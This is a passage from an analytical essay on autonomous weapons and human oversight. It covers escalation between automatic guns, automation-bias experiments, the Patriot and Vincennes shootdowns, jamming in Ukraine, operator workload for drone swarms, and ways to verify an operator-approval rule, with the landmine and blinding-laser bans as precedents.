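Leys also suggests that a shot nobody ordered might not count as an "armed attack", in which case the victim would have no right to respond with force. He relies on a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice distinguished between sending armed bands into another country and supplying weapons to rebels there. The comparison seems weak, because a state that deploys its own gun has not supplied it to somebody else. Leys's alternative, that lawyers could treat a small exchange between machines as a border incident, is more plausible. The state at fault would then owe compensation, but the other state would not be entitled to go to war.

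### Two machines that react to each other

An automatic gun on each side of the border creates a different risk. Each may follow sensible rules, but its behaviour now also depends on the other gun's rules, which its designers have never seen. Leys compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs helped to wipe about 10% off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. In another case, two booksellers' programs drove the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million, although neither had a rule to charge millions. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival charged about 1.27 times as much as the first, so each full round raised the price by about 27%. At that rate, a $40 book passes $23 million after 56 rounds.

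The same arithmetic applies to guns. Suppose one gun fires back *a* times as many rounds as it receives in each burst, and the other fires back *b* times as many. Each full exchange then multiplies the number of rounds per burst by *ab*.

- If both reply with 20% more, *ab* is 1.44. An opening burst of 10 rounds leads to a thirtieth reply of about 2,400 rounds, and if each reply takes two seconds, that is one minute later.
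- If both reply with exactly what they received, *ab* is 1, and they go on until one breaks or runs out of ammunition.
- If one replies with 50% more but the other with 40% less, *ab* is 0.9, and the exchange dies out.

These numbers are invented, and real gunfire would do damage and draw in other units. But the second case shows that a rule of equal response, although it sounds proportionate, never ends the exchange by itself. In the third case, one side's restraint ends the exchange even though the other side escalates. An army can therefore reduce the danger without knowing or changing its enemy's software, but it has to accept being outgunned for a while.

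Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt two hostile armies. A human who must approve each burst can partly fill this role, because the escalation loop stops whenever he hesitates, though a supervisor with two seconds to intervene probably cannot. As of 2020, Leys knew of no case in which two autonomous weapons had escalated a crisis in this way, so the argument still rests on comparisons with markets.

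Autonomous weapons might also restart a war that has ended. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. An underwater weapon that has lost contact with headquarters could sink a ship after a ceasefire for the same reason. Leys proposes a simple signal to indicate whether the war is still going on, and a timer that makes such weapons purely defensive if they receive no signal for, say, 72 hours. The timer works without a communication link or any judgement about intent.

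### Whether a machine may fire first to save itself

Much of soldiers' latitude to fire first comes from the danger they are in. It would be cruel to make a soldier wait until a man fires to be sure that he means to. A gun on a tower has no life to lose, which is why Arkin thought a machine could hold its fire for longer.

Leys would therefore require swarms of autonomous weapons to absorb the first strike before returning fire. If a swarm on patrol detects that a missile is about to destroy 5% to 10% of its drones, they may dodge, but they may not fire at the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. The same rule would stop them from shooting a child who seems to be pointing a rocket launcher at them. The loss of a few cheap drones is also far better evidence of an attack than a prediction is. The rule would prevent many exchanges of fire from starting by mistake, though it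 would not stop one that had already begun.

Political leaders already value machines and people differently. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill 150 people. He wrote that the strike was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The law is less settled. Some experts think an attack on military property alone can trigger the right of self-defence, but even on that view a state would have to justify killing people to save a machine.

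The obvious objection is that an enemy who knows the rule can shoot at the weapon without being fired on first. Losing one drone out of a hundred is tolerable, but losing the only gun guarding a road may leave the soldiers behind it exposed. Leys allows for this by letting a weapon fire first if people are in danger. But the sentry gun protects a base full of people, so its owner could describe almost any threat to the gun as a threat to them, and the exception could apply in nearly every case. The gun would also have to determine whether the man with the rifle means to shoot at the tower or at the barracks, which is harder than determining that he means to shoot.

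A workable rule would probably let the gun intercept a rocket already flying towards the barracks, but never let it shoot a person merely to prevent damage to itself. If a man seems about to fire on the barracks, an operator should decide whether to shoot him. Because the operator is safe in a distant bunker, he should wait a little longer than a frightened soldier at the gate would, unless the delay would put the people in the barracks in too much danger.

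## What an operator's approval adds and what waiting for it costs

Leaving that decision to an operator makes sense only if he is more likely than the gun to be right, and if the seconds he takes don't put the people in the barracks in too much danger. There is useful evidence on both points, but little of it comes from people deciding whether to shoot at other people.

### Automation bias

The main worry about operators is that they will approve whatever the machine suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines it as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies, so following good advice from a reliable system does not count. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to prefer one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

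Automation bias can lead an operator to approve a shot at a shepherd because the screen labels him a fighter. It can also lead someone supervising a gun that fires by itself to do nothing because no warning has appeared. Most experiments, including the two largest on military tasks, have tested only the first error, acting on bad advice.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong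 at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But they counted every change of answer, including the corrections a decision aid is meant to produce, so their results are better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who follows it too much.

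Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

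This is encouraging, but the civilians were very bad at the task. They got 52% of the practice rounds right, close to chance, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap between the groups remained, so skill probably doesn't fully explain it. They did not test which part of the cadets' education made the difference, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

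The percentages also include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer, so bad advice could not make it worse. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 11% of the cadets and 35% of the civilians who had been right gave up their answer because of the AI. On the same assumption, cadets ended up wrong in roughly 31% of the rounds with bad AI advice. They had made the mistake themselves in 23% of those rounds and switched to a wrong answer because of the AI in 8%. An army that worries only about automation bias may overlook the larger problem of operators who can't tell what they are looking at.

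Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians'. They appear to have counted everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, including people whose answer was already right, so the figure is very weak evidence of distrust.

Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. It is sensible to give more weight to an adviser known to be reliable, but it would be less sensible if the information about reliability came from the manufacturer's marketing.

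Other experiments give mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts doing their own kind of work, while many of the nine paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In a 2024 simulation, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people who were not trained soldiers to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their decisions in most cases.

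A trained operator doing a familiar job will probably resist bad advice better than those participants did. But a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator may therefore stop checking a sentry gun's targets after it has been right 500 times in a row.

### How much an attentive operator can change

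Even a perfectly rational operator may make little difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculated how little, using a mathematical model rather than an experiment. In their example, a weapon classifies each thing it detects as a target or not. The operator sees the classification, combines it with evidence of his own and decides whether to attack. His share in the outcome is

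share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Y* is the software's classification and *Z* is the outcome, attack or no attack. The entropy *H*(*Z*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) measures the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The operator's share is zero if an observer could predict every attack from the classifications alone, and 100% if the classifications are no help.

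Suppose the software classifies half the people it detects as fighters. An operator who always agrees with it has a share of 0%. If he overrules one in 100 classifications of each kind, his share is 8%, and if he overrules one in ten, it is 47%. The formula measures how much influence he has but not how well he uses it, so an operator who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%.

Douer and Meyer found that a rational operator's share depends mainly on how well he can distinguish targets from everything else compared with how well the software can. If both are good at it, his share is 40% to 60%. If the software is more than twice as sensitive as he is, his share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. This is reasonable rather than lazy, because an operator whose evidence is much weaker than the software's should defer to it.

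The operator's share rises again if his values differ from the programmers'. If they considered shooting a civilian somewhat worse than missing a fighter and he considers it far worse, he will refuse many attacks that the software recommends. His share can then reach 40% to 50%, even when the software is much more sensitive. This gives some support to those who want a human present because he may choose mercy.

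Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model supports a narrower conclusion, because it assumes that the operator has evidence independent of the software's. Without such evidence, the operator can add only his values. A rule that requires his approval should therefore also require that he be given independent evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

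Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system by a US Army psychologist who had worked on it for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

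In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. According to a British inquiry, the battery's screen showed the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. SpaceNews reported that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the shootdown.

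After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Much like an interlock, this prevented any missile from launching until someone brought a launcher to "ready".

In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false detection later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired immediately and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

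The official account put more weight on operator error. The Washington Post (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The two accounts are compatible, since the operators believed the jet was a missile because the system had reported one. Hawley adds that the officer never meant to approve a shot. The barrier prevented a launch until a human acted, as it was supposed to, but the action that released the missile also had a harmless purpose, so a control for approving attacks should have no other function.

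Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still considered the system a "substantial success" because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But the board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training for it, according to MIT Technology Review. Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and not preparing crews to oversee it. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley thought was made in hindsight.

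### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the advanced Aegis radar and weapons system, was fighting small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the US Navy's chief historian, the ship had followed them into Iranian waters against standing orders. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and its route passed over the ship.

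A sailor checking the aircraft's identification signal picked up a military code, most likely from a fighter parked at the airport, and announced that it was an F-14. The air defence team believed him. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) later established that the ship's own system had recorded a civilian code and a steady climb. Yet several crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up.

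Captain William Rogers was busy with the boats and a jammed gun. His large displays could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on his air defence officer, who passed on the reports without checking his own console. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The ship radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

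When the missiles left the ship, the airliner was at almost 13,000 feet and climbing, at about 385 knots. Crew members remembered 7,800 feet and about 445 knots. The investigators' medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which men who expected an attack unconsciously made the data fit. Cox describes a more ordinary mistake, a mixed-up track number. The airliner's number had changed, and the computer had given its old one, 4474, to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Cox's account doesn't explain why nobody checked, but the investigation's own data support it, because they show track 4474 at 448 knots.

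Rogers had also asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed to the attack as long as the ship warned the aircraft first. Less knew only what the *Vincennes* had told him and had no time to verify it, so his approval, a second safeguard, failed for the same reason as the first.

David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, had correctly concluded from the steady climb and the lack of fighter radar signals that the aircraft was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced Aegis system, had a better picture than he did.

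Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, go too far in writing that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, pointed out when he endorsed the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It measured the height and speed correctly, but people had to work out what the aircraft was. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Crowe was less sure, because an attacker could also have struck from 13,000 feet.

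An autonomous *Vincennes* would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Its programmers would have had to decide what it should do about an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship during a battle and did not answer warnings, and they might well have told it to fire. Better sensors have not ended such mistakes. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an American warship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after misidentifying it as a missile, though both crew members survived.

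### Approving 14,700 names

The value of an approval depends on how often operators reject bad recommendations without rejecting good ones. The imaginary city's classifier flagged 14,700 people, of whom 4,750 were fighters and 9,950 were not. Suppose operators now review every name.

| Operators reject | Fighters approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
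| Nobody | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 10% of the others | 4,750 | 8,955 | 35% |
| 80% of the others | 4,750 | 1,990 | 70% |
| 80% of the others and 20% of the fighters | 3,800 | 1,990 | 66% |
| Half of everyone, at random | 2,375 | 4,975 | 32% |
| 97.5% of the others | 4,750 | 249 | 95% |

Operators who catch one mistake in ten barely improve the list, although every person left on it now has a human's approval attached. Operators who catch 80% of the mistakes do a great deal of good but still approve attacks on almost 2,000 people who are not fighters. Rejecting names at random would also save lives without making the list more accurate, so a high refusal rate does not prove that operators are exercising judgement.

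The cadets' results don't belong in this table, because the cadets had a guide to the shapes of enemy aircraft, and human combatants have no distinctive shape. An operator who has only the phone records that the classifier used may not catch even 10% of its errors.

Reviewing names properly also takes a lot of work. One person could review the whole list in 82 hours at 20 seconds per name, but half an hour per name would take 7,350 hours, or about 46 people working full time for four weeks. An Israeli officer reported the faster rate for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong. They also report that 20 people in an American unit using the Maven targeting software matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not checking targets, but some must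 have been in a position to notice an error.

### What an approval needs to mean something

An operator needs time to look and to change his mind. No experiment has established a minimum, and the total time available can overstate how long he spends deciding. Rogers had over three and a half minutes, but the general who reviewed the case estimated that he spent less than one on the decision itself, because he was fighting boats for the rest. A base can often gain time by detecting people farther away. A man walking at 1.5 metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover 300 metres, so moving a camera farther out gives the operator more extra time than faster software would.

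The operator also needs the independent evidence that Douer and Meyer's model assumes. For the sentry gun, that might come from a second camera at another angle or a patrol he can call. The Patriot crews and Less lacked such evidence, and having more people agree with the same bad report would not have helped them.

Authority to refuse is harder to check. Nearly every operator has it on paper, but whether he can use it depends on what happens to him afterwards. If he refuses and the man turns out to be a bomber, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas an army that rarely investigates may never find out that he approved an attack on a shepherd. Rogers was thinking of the *Stark*, whose crew had failed to fire the year before, with deadly results. An army that wants honest refusals has to protect the operators who make them, even when a refusal turns out badly.

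An operator's workload can be too light as well as too heavy. After the Patriot accidents, the American general in charge of air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Airports partly address this problem by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners looking and shows how many weapons they miss. An army could do the same with recorded alarms, some of them showing farmers or surrendering soldiers. It would then know what share of false alarms each operator rejects, and could take an operator off duty when that share falls. These tests would have to run on a console that cannot fire, or with the gun safely disconnected.

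### Why missile defence cannot wait

A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light, so no crew could approve an interception. A ship has longer, but the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 27 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second, and the interceptor's flight takes up part of that time. If several missiles come at once, approving each interception may mean losing the ship. Hawley, who is deeply sceptical of automation, accepts that ballistic missile defence is too fast and too complicated for an operator to control directly.

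People are much slower than missiles. An attacker running at 4 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cross 200 metres of open ground, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover 300 metres. Those times are short, but an operator who is awake and has a clear picture can use them to decide whether to approve firing.

Threats that arrive too fast for an operator to approve a response are usually projectiles. A gun that intercepts rockets without waiting for approval does not have to select a person as a target, and if it fires at a rocket that was not there, nobody dies as long as its rounds land somewhere empty. The need for speed therefore supports exempting defences against projectiles from operator approval, but it gives little support to exempting attacks on the people who fire them.

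Gunfire is the difficult case because a sentry gun cannot intercept bullets. It can stop them only by shooting the gunman. If a man with a machine gun opens fire on the barracks, an operator who takes five seconds to approve return fire gives him five more seconds to kill people. A gun that traced the shots and fired back at once might save lives. But armies already have sensors that locate gunfire, and these could turn the barrel towards the source while the operator looks. Approval would then add only the time the operator takes to recognise a man who is actually shooting, which should be one of the easier judgements he has to make. Some soldiers might still die because of that delay, and a supporter of mandatory approval should admit it.

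The exemption for missile defence also carries risks. The Patriot crews were looking for missiles, but their system killed three allied airmen. Any missile defence system can kill people by mistaking their aircraft for a missile, so the exemption needs limits on where and when the automatic mode is on.

### Jamming and the last kilometre

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that armies need more autonomy. Pilots fly small attack drones by radio, using the view from the drone's camera, and both armies jam these links. Jamming is worst near the target because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a truck-mounted jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times as strongly as the pilot's. If the jammer is 100 metres away, its signal is 10,000 times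 as strong. Hills and trees also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives. Radios can filter out some of the interference, but the link tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack, when the pilot needs it most.

Last-mile autonomy solves much of this. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of attacks that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Those figures do not seem to come from a controlled trial, and drone makers benefit from high figures. An improvement half as large would still explain the Ukrainian defence ministry's tests of September 2026.

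Jamming creates a need for weapons that can keep following a chosen target without a link to the pilot. Such a weapon is still semi-autonomous, unlike one that looks for its own targets, but engineers can blur the difference. If a truck the pilot picked disappears behind a barn for four seconds and a truck then comes out, software has to determine whether it is the same one. Allowing a longer gap, or a wider area in which the drone may look again, gradually turns following into searching. A rule could require the drone to break off when it loses its target for more than a second or two.

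That limit matters more with people than with vehicles. Trucks differ in shape and keep to roads. Soldiers in the same uniform look alike from above, and they run into trenches and come out beside each other. Software that reliably tracks one truck may easily switch from one soldier to another.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both armies have used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the range, usually to between 10 and 20 kilometres. Within that range, the pilot keeps control until impact and can still steer the drone away if a soldier raises his hands.

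Neither method helps a drone that has flown beyond every link to look for something whose position nobody knows. An army must then either attack without an operator's approval or not attack at all. The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia without antennas appear to have been such weapons, and so were the ten that Kokhanovskyy said had hunted near Bakhmut. Most of the valuable targets that far away are objects, such as fuel tanks, air defence launchers and trucks. A ban on searching for people would still let an army search for many of these objects, subject to other rules.

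The Ukrainian ban on full autonomy that Kokhanovskyy described is also evidence about whether armies need to give up operator approval. Ukraine has the strongest reason to give it up, because it is fighting for its survival against a larger army, but so far it seems to have judged that it can fight without doing so. It may only have concluded that the technology was not good enough yet, a reason that could disappear as the technology improves. Ukraine may also change its mind for other reasons, particularly if Russian drones start to hunt soldiers without operators.

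### Swarms

A swarm of drones may find targets faster than people can judge them. Suppose 100 drones each find a possible target every five minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge one. That makes 20 decisions a minute, enough to keep ten operators constantly busy.

Ten would not be enough in practice, because alarms come in bunches. In the simplest model of a queue with one operator, the average time between an alarm and his decision is

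*t* / (1 − *u*),

where *t* is the time he needs for one decision and *u* is the proportion of his time that he is busy. With *t* at 30 seconds, an operator who is busy half the time answers in one minute on average. If he is busy 90% of the time, the average is five minutes, by which time the man in the picture has gone. An army that wants timely approvals has to let its operators sit idle for much of the day, and commanders dislike paying for idleness.

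The 100 drones would need 20 operators if each operator is to be busy half the time. Giving each drone its own pilot would take 100 people, so a swarm that waits for approval can still run with far fewer. Supporters of full autonomy often leave out this comparison when they say that no one could control a swarm. Operators only have to judge what the drones find, not steer them. The drones can also send a few still pictures, which are easier to get past a jammer than continuous video.

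The arrangement fails in a battle. If the swarm reaches a trench system and finds 60 men within a minute, the operators need 30 minutes to decide on them all but have perhaps two before the drones start being shot down. They can let most of the men go, which leaves much of the swarm unused. They can glance at each picture for two seconds, which makes their approval nearly worthless. Or one of them can look at the whole trench and approve an attack on everyone in it for the next minute. This last option is probably best, since somebody has at least seen the men and judged them as a group. But it can't protect a man who surrenders during that minute, and a rule requiring separate approval for each person would forbid it.

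### Which needs a semi-autonomous weapon can meet

| Military need | Can a semi-autonomous weapon meet it? |
|---|---|
| Keep soldiers out of danger at a fence or in a trench | Yes, with an operator in a bunker |
| Hit a chosen moving target despite jamming | Mostly, by locking on or by using a cable |
| Destroy a fixed site beyond radio range | Yes, if a person picked the site |
| Guard a long border with few soldiers | Mostly, if the links work and enough operators are awake |
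| Answer sudden gunfire | Yes, but a few seconds later |
| Stop a rush by many attackers at once | Partly, if an operator may approve an attack on a group |
| Intercept missiles, rockets and shells | Often not, but no person has to be the target |
| Search for soldiers beyond any link | No |
| Attack scattered infantry with a large swarm | Not without many operators, or group approvals |

Requiring an operator's approval leaves fewer military needs unmet than the general claim that modern war is too fast for people implies, but those needs are not trivial. For example, an outnumbered army might very much want to send drones after infantry that its operators cannot see. Anyone who would forbid this has to argue that the danger to protected people outweighs the advantage, or that the army will be better off if its enemy is forbidden too.

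Experiments could settle much of this dispute, but nobody seems to have published any. An army could use the same scenes to test a gun that decides alone, a gun with a supervisor and a gun with an operator who must approve each shot. The scenes would include attackers, farmers with tools, medics, wounded men and people surrendering in different ways, and the operators would work full shifts with long quiet periods. Researchers would count the protected people shot, the attackers missed and the seconds lost. They would need many scenes, because *n* independent tests without a mistake show with 95% confidence only that a weapon's error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a weapon would shoot fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering soldiers would take about 3,000 surrenders without an error.

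The need for autonomy could be measured too. Ukrainian units could count the attacks that failed because the pilot lost the link, exclude those that would have succeeded with a fiber-optic cable or a drone that locked onto a target the pilot had chosen, and then count how many of the rest were aimed at people. If few remain, jamming is a poor reason to let drones search for soldiers. If many remain, those who want mandatory approval will have to say how many failed attacks they would accept to keep it.

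## Whether a rule could be agreed and checked

An army may tolerate some failed attacks if it is confident that its enemy has accepted the same rule. That confidence is hard to get with the gun beside the road, because an inspector would find the same camera, computer and mount whether the gun waits for an operator or fires by itself. Soldiers at the base could also change the software an hour after the inspector leaves.

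Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Inspectors could easily check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since most of these have no room for a crew. But such a ban would also prohibit remotely piloted drones, which neither camp is asking armies to give up.

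### Checking attacks instead of software

Gubrud and Altmann would therefore have inspectors check what happened in particular attacks. The state would keep the sealed record of what the operator saw and did. An international organisation would hold only the time of the command and a short code computed from that record. Its inspectors would visit bases periodically to collect new codes and make sure the recording devices still worked.

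Suppose villagers say that the sentry gun killed a farmer at 1:40 a.m. with nobody at the controls. The organisation asks for the record of that shot, recomputes its code and compares the result with the code it holds. If the codes match, and the record shows that the operator's command came before the shot, the accusation looks much weaker. If the device on the gun logged a shot at 1:40 but the console has no command from that time, the gun probably fired by itself.

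An unaltered record could still have been false from the start. A state could film a soldier's hands on the controls while a program sent the command. The method works badly for drones that explode on their targets, because the explosion destroys the device on the drone and leaves only the console's record. It also cannot detect a weapon that the state never registered.

The organisation's database would contain codes and the time of every attack. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into it would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the codes, but an enemy could learn from the times how often a unit fires and when it stops. Designers could probably seal the times as well and reveal one only during an inquiry. States would still have to register their remotely operated weapons and let inspectors into their bases.

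A hardware interlock would give those inspectors something to look at. If an army has removed the interlocks from a proportion *q* of its guns, inspectors who examine *n* guns at random will find at least one altered gun with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1% of the guns were altered, inspectors would have a 39% chance of finding at least one altered gun by examining 50, and a 95% chance by examining 300. They would have to choose the guns themselves, and the army could still remove interlocks after they left.

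| Measure | What it could detect | What it would miss | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting interlocks | Missing or bypassed interlocks on declared guns | Undeclared guns and later changes | Access to bases and hardware |
| Sealed records | Shots without a prior command, and altered records | Staged commands and unregistered weapons | Attack times, and the records of disputed attacks |
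| Watching for tests | Large trials of weapons that fire by themselves | Simulations and small trials | Little, since satellites watch already |
| Examining wreckage | Targeting code or missing antennas | Encrypted or destroyed computers | Nothing by choice |
| Protecting insiders who report breaches | Orders to do without the operator | Breaches where nobody dares to report | Some control over soldiers and engineers |

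In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need large tests, which would be difficult to hide. This is still plausible for a swarm built to sink warships, but less so for small drones. The test near Bakhmut, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy described, needed only ten drones, and the public heard about it two years later because a manufacturer talked. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia was more informative, but only because nobody had encrypted the drones' computers, and an army that expected investigators would probably encrypt them.

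The treaty's definition would also affect what inspectors have to prove. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the CCW expert group said in September 2026 that its working description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" do, which inspectors can't examine. On the chair's reading, a sentry gun with an unused autonomous mode would probably count as autonomous even if an operator approved every shot. It is less clear whether a gun that needed new software to operate autonomously would count. If a ban adopted the same description, a government that wanted to keep its semi-autonomous guns would have a good reason to fit hardware interlocks, because they would be the easiest way to show that the guns can't fire without an operator.

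These measures would make it harder to use autonomous weapons repeatedly without being found out, although a determined state could still prepare them in secret. Most of the laws of war do less to make repeated violations hard to hide.

### Blinding lasers

Some weapons bans have no inspectors. In 1995 states agreed on a CCW protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Gubrud and Altmann point out that it has no compliance measures, and neither do the bans on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, yet states regularly respect all three. States respect the laser ban even though blinding lasers can be built. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one, and the United States had several laser weapons in development.

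Armies gave up very little under the ban on blinding lasers. Blinding an enemy soldier is rarely much more useful than shooting him, and every army had reason to fear what such lasers would do to its own soldiers. Armies could also keep their rangefinders and target markers, which can damage eyes but have other purposes. A breach would be hard to hide, since military hospitals would notice dozens of soldiers with burned retinas.

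Campaigners can fairly cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it comes into wide use. But a bullet makes the same wound whether or not an operator approved the shot, so doctors could not detect a breach of a rule requiring approval. The temptation to break such a rule would also be greater, at least for an army that wants to send drones after infantry where no radio link can reach.

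A ban that nobody can verify would still affect governments that take the law seriously. They would not buy banned weapons, sell them abroad or train soldiers to use them. The sceptics' best reply is that the ban would restrain those governments much more than their enemies.

### The landmine ban and the states that left it

Governments negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the CCW because CCW members had agreed only on tighter restrictions in May 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign one. The negotiating rules allowed a vote, and 122 states signed the treaty. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Russia and China did not join either.

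Two things made the mine ban possible. Governments already had evidence of the harm, since the ICRC estimated in the mid-1990s that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. Mines were also easier to give up because a study the ICRC commissioned from military officers found that they had seldom decided a battle.

Since then, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once made them have stopped. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, counted about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Not all of that fall was due to the treaty, because several wars also ended in those years. By 2024 the count had risen above 6,000 again. States that had never joined, above all Russia and Myanmar, did much of the new mine-laying.

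The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to report on their stocks and allows fact-finding missions, but it has no permanent inspectorate. Gubrud and Altmann describe the survey run by anti-mine campaigners as the treaty's de facto verification system, and they want a similar body for autonomous weapons. Its researchers would have a harder job. Researchers can dig up a mine, photograph it and often trace it to its manufacturer, but they can't tell from an empty cartridge beside a sentry gun who approved the shot.

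The mine ban also contains something close to a rule requiring an operator's approval. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, so it doesn't cover a munition that a soldier fires by remote control. With the American army's Spider, for example, tripwires alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire a grenade. Early plans also gave Spider a "battlefield override", which would have let the victim set it off without an operator. Campaigners objected, and the army later dropped the feature. An army that needed to guard ground could therefore manage with an operator, but a small change would have let the same equipment work without one.

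Then Russia's neighbours began to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew with effect from December 2025, Finland from January 2026 and Poland from February. All five said the threat from Russia had changed their security. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

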